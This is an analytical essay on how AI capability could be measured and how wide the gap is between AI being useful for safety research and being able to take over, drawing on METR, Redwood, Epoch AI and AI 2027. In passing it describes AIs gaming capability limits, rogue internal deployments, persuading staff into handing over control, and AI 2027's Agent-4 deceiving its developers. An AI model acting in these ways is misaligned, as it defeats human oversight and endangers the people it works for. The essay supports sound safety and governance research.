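$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}.$$

If a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to show that they had the required safeguards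 before going below it.

Measuring capability by perplexity has practical advantages over the scales companies use now. A computer can measure perplexity in minutes, and nobody has to time people on week-long tasks or ask staff how much faster they think AI makes them. Perplexity also keeps falling gradually as models improve, whereas many benchmarks become useless once models can solve nearly all the problems in them.

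Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first train today's models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software or running experiments without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore be on opposite sides of the danger threshold.

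Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could, for example, make its model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its other abilities intact. Keeping the passages secret would help against some tricks, but the company could still make its model worse at predicting text in general.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because that would let them keep improving their models without reaching the limit. This could make AI more dangerous at a given perplexity. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, this kind of training leads an AI called Agent-4 to work against its developers.

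Companies might be able to manage some of these problems by combining perplexity with tests of what models can do. They would still have to decide where to set each limit, because perplexity can rank models trained in similar ways but can't show which score is dangerous or which safeguards would be enough.

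## Whether one scale can hold both thresholds when abilities are uneven

Kaplan's objection to perplexity applies to any single score, because two AIs can get the same score by being good at different things. Suppose an evaluator rates two AIs out of 100 on each of four abilities.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 40 |
| Research judgement | 80 | 40 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 80 |
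| Long-term planning | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Suppose also that useful safety research requires scores of at least 70 in both coding and research judgement, while talking a company's staff into handing over control requires at least 70 in both persuasion and long-term planning. System A is then useful but not dangerous, and System B is the reverse. No average score marks the usefulness threshold correctly, because a threshold at 60 or below would wrongly count System B as useful and a higher one would wrongly exclude System A.

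Researchers call an uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses like this a *jagged profile*.

### The weakest ability and the strongest

How uneven abilities affect the window depends on how many abilities each threshold requires. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, so it arrives only when its weakest important ability is good enough. If a threshold requires only one of several abilities, an AI crosses it as soon as the strongest of them is good enough. METR treated danger this way in its 2025 argument about OpenAI's models, in which the ability either to speed up research tenfold or to survive without human help would have been a cause for concern.

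Suppose AI is useful once it scores 60 in *every* ability and dangerous once it scores 80 in *any* of them. Let $s$ be the distance from an AI's average to its strongest ability, and also from its average to its weakest. The AI becomes useful at an average of $60+s$ and dangerous at an average of $80-s$, so the width of the window is

$$(80-s)-(60+s)=20-2s.$$

| Spread ($s$) | Useful from an average of | Dangerous from an average of | Window |
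|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 20 points |
| 5 | 65 | 75 | 10 points |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | None |
| 15 | 75 | 65 | None, and danger comes first |

Unevenness widens the window if the requirements are reversed, so that one strong ability is enough to make AI useful but a takeover needs all of them. With a spread of 10, AI is then useful from an average of 50 and dangerous only from 90.

Real thresholds are probably a mixture. Each route to catastrophe requires several abilities, and the weakest of them limits how far an AI can get on that route. An AI that is excellent at persuasion but can't plan more than a day ahead, for example, won't get far with a takeover. But an AI needs only one route that works. Countermeasures can block routes one at a time. For example, a company that knew persuasion was System B's strength could stop it from talking to staff without a monitor.

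People can also make up for an AI's weaknesses when it does useful work. An AI that codes well but chooses experiments badly can still help a team that chooses them for it. A rogue AI would have to supply the missing ability itself or get it from people it had deceived or coerced. This difference makes it more likely that AI becomes transformatively useful before it becomes capable of catastrophe, though the work left to people still limits how fast a team can go.

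### How uneven AI is

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI with all 100 would match a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
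|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but both models scored zero at storing long-term memories, so a scale that tracked only the weakest ability would have shown no progress. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the individual scores are out of date.

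The table doesn't show some of the unevenness, because an AI much better at mathematics than a well-educated adult would still get only 10 points. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics. If danger depends on an AI's greatest strengths, a scale that stops at ordinary human ability gives little warning of it.

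An AI can also sometimes do a job despite scoring zero on an ability. For instance, an AI that can't store memories can keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying abilities, not tasks that an AI could complete by working around a weakness. They say their score doesn't directly predict which work AI can automate.

METR's November update tests abilities closer to those that safety research requires. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

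The first task, designing evaluations, is almost a direct test of usefulness because it is a large part of METR's own work. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

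Philosophical arguments are hard to score because experts often disagree about the right conclusion. Redwood Research has built a test of the same skill in which experts instead rate the quality of individual arguments. According to Epoch AI, the test contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in fields such as decision theory and AI safety. A model does well if its ratings of these arguments correlate with the experts'.

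*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI judges proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs, chosen using judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. Human researchers agree with the preferred answer about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. However, a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

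Greenblatt found a similar contrast in spring 2026, even among tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research reports that he gave AI agents two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, the same setup made a few days' to just over a week's progress. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the research task was to improve something that people had already optimised well.

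Abilities are uneven even within AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined where coding agents help its researchers and where they remain unreliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). "Coding" and "research judgement" are therefore averages over quite different skills.

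### The case for a common scale

Although AI's abilities are uneven, they tend to improve together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank AI models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

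Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, finding the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum accounts for about half the variation and gives fairly similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and common sense. The second is only borderline significant, and the rest look like noise.

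Abilities can be correlated across models and still be at very different levels. If every model scored 40 points lower in research judgement than in coding, the two scores would correlate perfectly. Krakauer (2026) makes the related point in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has.

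One scale could therefore hold both thresholds even if AIs' abilities are uneven, provided that all AIs with the same score had similar strengths and weaknesses. For instance, the usefulness threshold could be at 155 on the ECI and the danger threshold at 170, even if an AI at 170 was still poor at philosophy. Systems A and B are a problem for a single scale because they have the same score but different strengths and weaknesses.

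Epoch AI's correlations probably overstate how similar those profiles are. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover long periods. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 14, but shoe size is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. People judging whether a new AI is dangerous will mostly compare it with others of its own generation.

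The benchmarks also leave out much of what matters for a takeover. None of the twelve weighted most heavily in the first component tests persuasion or the ability to deceive a monitor. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ and argues that a talent for scoring well across benchmarks may give a badly distorted picture of capability.

A common scale also has to predict real work. In spring, Greenblatt thought that AI's time horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap wasn't growing rapidly. Naam argues that the gap is much larger and is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predict. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. But if Naam is right, each point on the ECI adds less useful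 work than its users expect, and the usefulness threshold is higher on the scale than they would place it.

Researchers can also report several numbers instead of one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method, published in *Nature*, that uses a profile of an AI's separate abilities to predict how well it will do on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could use a profile like that to distinguish System A from System B, as long as it included persuasion and planning.

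### Research judgement when results are easy to check

Research judgement may be catching up in at least one kind of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, P-Zero Research, 2026) measured it separately from coding. The tested AI could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code.

The test has eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI with the best human attempt. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits.

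Their main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2x. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

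In spring, Greenblatt thought that AI was at least several years away from using expensive experiments as efficiently as top human experts. AI reached that level on these eight problems in about half a year. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that putting their trend into the AI Futures Model would move its median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this substitution naive.

The AIs' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months, from 2023 to 2026. AI now reaches the experts' level much sooner, but it isn't moving beyond that level any faster than before. The time saved would help a safety team that is short of chips, but a team looking for a method that no expert has found needs better final results.

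Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. They also gave the AIs the problems, so the test doesn't cover deciding what to study, where AIs still seem weak. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly don't choose better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models choose research problems and methods. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison may be too harsh on the models, because a proposal can be good even if nobody publishes anything like it within a year.

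Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how easy the work is to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and computers can check the answers. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

### Whether unevenness widens or closes the window

If AI is strongest where results are easy to check, it should become useful for what Carlsmith calls empirical safety research well before it is good at the conceptual kind.

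The abilities needed for a takeover are also uneven. Success at hacking is easy to check, because an AI either gets into a computer or doesn't, and Greenblatt found AIs quite good at it. Planning a takeover is hard to practise, because an AI would get little feedback until it tried and might not get a second attempt. Poor judgement could keep an AI with superhuman hacking skills below the danger threshold for some time, which would widen the window. This protection is weaker if countermeasures are so bad that hacking alone lets the AI do catastrophic harm.

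The order could be reversed if the danger comes from what AI helps to build. Greenblatt thinks AIs with mediocre judgement could speed up AI research a great deal if they worked like very fast engineers, with people supplying the ideas. A company could then build a dangerous successor before any AI could reliably tell whether that successor was safe, as happens with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

Uneven abilities therefore probably make it harder for today's kind of AI to take over directly, while leaving people less time to prepare for the next kind. Whether the second effect outweighs the first depends on how much safety work is easy to check. Baig and colleagues' result suggests that for now people will have to choose the projects but can use AI to carry them out.

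### Whether developers can shape the profile

A company that understood these effects might try to build something like System A on purpose. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that affect whether it could succeed. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well an AI does at everything, so developers can only raise its scores together. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

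The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is some evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, but worse at video and very hard mathematics than their general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably gave Claude this profile deliberately.

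Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence. It gives more weight to the large sums that companies spend on specialised training data, though training on that data might also improve other abilities. It suggests testing AIs on something unusual that they can't have seen in training. If the results still tracked general capability, that would favour the deep world.

Developers can at least strengthen some weak abilities. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple extra training made a model better at evaluating arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The model improved mostly at recognising low-quality criticisms, many of them written by AI. It stayed better than the original when the criticisms were reworded, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise a style of writing. The gain is modest, but a model that can reject bad arguments would help people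 who have more AI-written safety research than they can read.

Greenblatt thinks that judgement in one field currently transfers poorly to others, and that an AI acquires such judgement mostly through its initial training on text or through practice in that field. If so, a company could improve an AI's judgement of safety research without making it much better at planning a takeover. But the company couldn't rely on training in coding to produce good judgement about safety.

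Keeping dangerous abilities low is likely to be harder, because customers want agents that can plan, and months-long safety research projects require planning too. A company might instead divide the work among specialised systems, each with a gap in its abilities. It would then have to control how they communicate, because systems A and B working together would have 80 in all four abilities, enough to be both useful and dangerous.

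## Where the estimates disagree and which assumptions cause it

Cotra warned in April 2026 that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect it within a few years. Estimates of the usefulness and danger thresholds differ at least as much in their definitions, and they also use different units. The table below lists the main estimates. "Inferred" marks a threshold that the source describes but does not name.

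| Source | Usefulness threshold | Danger threshold | Unit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI | At or below the same level | Ability to perform a pivotal act | None |
| Rogero | Can solve alignment | Can defeat humanity, or design a successor that can | Abilities required | Probably none |
| Carlsmith | Can radically improve safety work | Has a plan for disempowering humanity with a non-trivial chance of success | Tasks AI can do | Not stated |
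| Greenblatt | Between a 3x and a 10x AI (inferred) | Not stated; unmitigated risk is 0.25% at 3x, 5% at 10x and 25% at full automation | Research labour acceleration | Not stated |
| Bowman | Begins to match people at remote jobs (inferred) | Not stated | Comparison with people | Not stated |
| Cotra | Not stated | Not stated; takeover is trivial at production supremacy and may be possible earlier | Output without humans | Not stated; research parity to production parity takes about 2.5 years |
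| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder (inferred) | Superhuman AI researcher (inferred) | Research milestones | Six months |
| AI Futures Model | Not stated | Not stated | Research milestones | Not stated; automated coder to ASI takes 1 to 2 years |
| METR, 2025 | Not stated | Above 20 hours | Time horizon | Not stated |
| Clymer and colleagues | Not stated | Can quickly produce AI capable of catastrophe, with few resources | Time, chips and staff needed | Not stated |
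| Anthropic's policy | Not stated | Not stated; safeguards begin at 2x | Overall progress speed-up | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated; 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can do every task | Comparison with workers | Not stated |

The sources that place both thresholds mostly describe them in words, while those that give numbers usually omit at least one threshold. *AI 2027*, which is a story, is the only source that gives a definite length for the window between them. Checking that length against other sources requires taking the two thresholds from different rows and converting between units.

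### Testing a conversion from hours to research speed

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt guessed in late 2024 that a 4-hour time horizon would go with a 3x research labour acceleration, and a 2-day horizon (16 working hours) with 10x. If $h$ is the horizon in hours and $L$ is the labour acceleration, the simplest curve through both guesses is

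$$L = 3\left(\frac{h}{4}\right)^{0.87}.$$

AI passed both horizons within the next two years, so the guesses can now be compared with later estimates.

| Date | Longest horizon | Acceleration from the 2024 guesses | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 4 h 50 min (Opus 4.5) | 3.5x | 1.4x, for research engineering only |
| April 2026 | At least 12 h (Mythos Preview) | 8x or more | 1.55x |
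| November 2026 | About 40 h (GPT-6 Astra) | 22x | 3.8x, or about 2.35x if Anthropic added chips in step with AI's help |

The first two estimates in the last column are Greenblatt's own. The November figures come from applying Redwood Research's formula to METR's findings at Anthropic, but GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, which would make the mismatch worse.

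The same kind of curve drawn through the April and November estimates puts a 3x acceleration at about 30 hours instead of 4, and 10x at 110 to 150 hours instead of 16. Someone using the 2024 conversion would have announced a 3x AI around the end of 2025, roughly ten months too early.

Both levels moved up by a similar factor, so the distance between them hardly changed. It was two doublings of the horizon in 2024 and is still about two, or around seven months at the current pace. This assumes the 3.8x figure; with 2.35x, the distance grows to four or five doublings, or well over a year. These estimates rest on two rough data points, which can't support a much firmer conclusion.

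Part of the mismatch arises because Greenblatt and METR consider different sets of tasks. Greenblatt's hours refer to *t-AGI*, a framework in which an AI reaches the four-hour level when, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most experts who are given four hours. METR measures horizons mainly on software tasks with checkable answers, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore be far below Greenblatt's four-hour level.

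From the start, Greenblatt wasn't confident that task length would turn out to be the key variable, and he didn't know how anyone would measure t-AGI even in principle. In spring 2026, he expected that by the end of the year AIs would have horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet Redwood Research reports that he gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. These forecasts show that AIs could have very long horizons on some tasks well before they fully automate AI research, so a threshold in hours is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

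### Helping researchers or replacing them

Greenblatt, Carlsmith and Christiano count AI as useful when it greatly increases what human researchers get done. Rogero has in mind an AI that could solve alignment itself, and Bowman's second chapter begins when AI can replace people who work remotely. Requiring AI to replace people rather than assist them raises the usefulness threshold but not the danger threshold, so the window between them shrinks.

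*AI 2027* shows how much this can matter. On the reading in the table, AI becomes useful with Agent-3 in March 2027 and dangerous with Agent-4 in September. If AI counts as useful only when it can do alignment research that works without people checking it, Agent-3 no longer qualifies, because on hard questions it gives the answers that staff want to hear. The first system in the story that can solve alignment is Agent-4, which works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The stricter definition therefore puts both thresholds at Agent-4 and removes the six-month gap, without any change in the systems' abilities.

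People who agree that the target is replacement can still disagree about how much ability it takes. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement at over 60% by the end of 2028. That is about twice the figure Greenblatt gave the same spring for a similar milestone. Clark argues that AI research needs few radical ideas and that researchers mostly make some part of a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI can already automate much of this engineering, and perhaps all of it. Greenblatt puts more weight on choosing the right experiments, where he has found AI much weaker.

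If Clark is right about AI research, the window could still be narrow, because AI might build stronger successors by hard work alone while alignment still needs conceptual advances that hard work doesn't supply. Clark does cite an experiment in which a team of Anthropic's AI agents, given a research direction, beat a human-designed baseline on the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. But the experiment was small, and the method hasn't yet carried over to a production model.

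### Taking over or building something that can

Carlsmith and Greenblatt define danger as AI systems being able to disempower people themselves. Rogero also counts an AI that could design a successor able to do so, as does the second threshold that Clymer and colleagues propose. Counting successors lowers the danger threshold by an amount that depends on how quickly an AI that is good at AI research could build a much more capable one. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher could build ASI within a year, a danger threshold set at ASI would drop to the level of the superhuman AI researcher.

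If danger were defined even more broadly, so that an undetected group of rogue agents counted as a catastrophe, AI would already have become dangerous, before becoming transformatively useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on its first study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This was in the first half of 2026, when Greenblatt thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research labour by only about 1.55x.

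It shouldn't count as one, because a small rogue deployment might achieve nothing before somebody noticed it, and METR later agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. The finding is more useful as evidence about motive, since it challenges the expectation that AIs will stay well behaved until they are nearly able to take over.

Clark gives a further reason to count successors. If a method of aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and each generation trains the next, the accuracy left after $n$ generations is $0.999^n$, or about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that errors only accumulate, when people or AIs could correct some of them at each step. It still shows why an aligned first generation might not be enough.

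### Fixed or changing countermeasures

Greenblatt's risk figures assume only ordinary precautions. If people will accept a 5% risk, the danger threshold on his figures is the 10x AI. A cautious reader might also put the usefulness threshold there, so that the two thresholds coincide.

Now suppose countermeasures make every risk five times smaller. The risk at full automation falls from 25% to 5%, so the danger threshold moves up to full automation, and the window expands to include everything between a 10x AI and full automation. Carlsmith's account and the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* both allow for this kind of change, but the AI Futures Model does not include countermeasures.

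Countermeasures may also get worse as AI improves. Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company's staff can carefully review 1,000 changes a week and its AIs start producing 4,000, three-quarters of the changes won't get a careful human review. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision and leaves people less time to make it.

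Other effects work in the opposite direction. AI agents leave detailed logs of what they do, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. AI can also do some of the reviewing, if people can trust it. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will be larger. Holding countermeasures fixed is therefore not reliably cautious, because the real danger threshold could be lower than the resulting estimate.

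### How far computing power limits research

Forecasters disagree widely about how much labour would have to speed up to double the overall pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's central estimate is 5.3x. He thinks the AI Futures Model would give around 8x, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview implied about 40x. His own formula gives 3.7x to 21x across the range of exponents he finds plausible. A trigger such as Anthropic's, which depends on overall progress, could therefore correspond to a mildly helpful AI or an extremely helpful one.

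A tighter limit on computing power gives safety researchers more time with each generation of AI. The table shows how much work they could do per step of AI progress with a 10x AI, compared with having no AI. The exponent is the weight on labour in Redwood Research's formula, so a low exponent means chips matter more.

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress | Safety work per step, if it needs only labour | Safety work per step, if it needs chips as much as AI research does |
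|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7x | 6.0x | 1.2x |
| 0.55 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 1.3x |
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 2.7x | 1.4x |

The values differ more between the last two columns than between the rows, so whether safety research needs a lot of computing power matters more here than the exponent forecasters usually argue about. Companies could change the result by giving safety teams a larger share of their chips.

Neither side has strong public evidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once extra research chips are counted, future progress depends more on chip supply than METR's estimate suggests.

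Changing the definition of "useful" or "dangerous" moves the capability thresholds, while computing power mostly changes how long AI stays between them. Computing power can also move the danger threshold if that threshold counts the successors an AI could build, because an AI with few chips may be unable to build one.

### Whether takeover requires control of physical industry

If AI can't take over until it can run its chip factories and power plants without people, the danger threshold comes years after research parity on Cotra's April dates and could come decades after it on Lee's. If AI can instead get people to do the physical work, as in *AI 2027* and probably in Christiano's forecast, the danger threshold could be at or below research parity.

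This assumption can change the length of the window more than any other. Cotra herself rejects the strict version. So the long gaps between research and industrial milestones are poor evidence of a long window, unless there is separate reason to think people would refuse to work for AI or wouldn't be fooled into it.

### The objection that capability is the wrong thing to measure

Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, questions the practice of estimating these capability levels. They treat AI as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without being an autonomous, superintelligent entity. They distinguish an AI's capability from its *power*, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI that can plan a bank robbery has no power over a bank that gives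 it no access. They therefore think risk depends heavily on what people let AI do, and they expect people to be slow to hand over control where mistakes do serious harm.

There is good evidence that high test scores don't translate directly into large effects. OpenAI built GDPval with help from hundreds of experts to test AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after the test came out, but that AI's economic effects remained muted. Similarly, METR thought Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk even if they had crossed a capability threshold.

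One reply is that a well-defined danger threshold already includes deployment, because it depends on countermeasures such as restricting the AI's access. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, for example, depends partly on access. Carlsmith could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about power and still ask how capable an AI has to be before restrictions stop working. The objection is stronger against surveys and forecasting models, whose milestones are defined without regard to access.

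A second reply is that slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks would do little to reduce the risk from AI companies, which are adopting AI quickly and are where a dangerous successor would come from. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that these companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. METR found plausible means and motive for rogue deployments in these companies.

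Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have to prove itself in less critical settings before people trust it with more. That should catch an AI that is careless or takes its instructions too literally, but it works much less well against one that behaves until it has enough access, which is how Agent-4 comes to run its company's cybersecurity in AI 2027. An AI that is good enough at hacking or persuasion can also gain access nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become vastly better than trained people at persuasion. If they are right, gaining access this way would require either very careless people or an AI with other strengths.

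The objection does suggest better things to measure. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of their AIs' permissions and record how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions. These records would show an AI's power growing even if its test scores were not. They can't show in advance what the next model would do with the same permissions, so a company deciding whether to train it would still need to estimate its capability.
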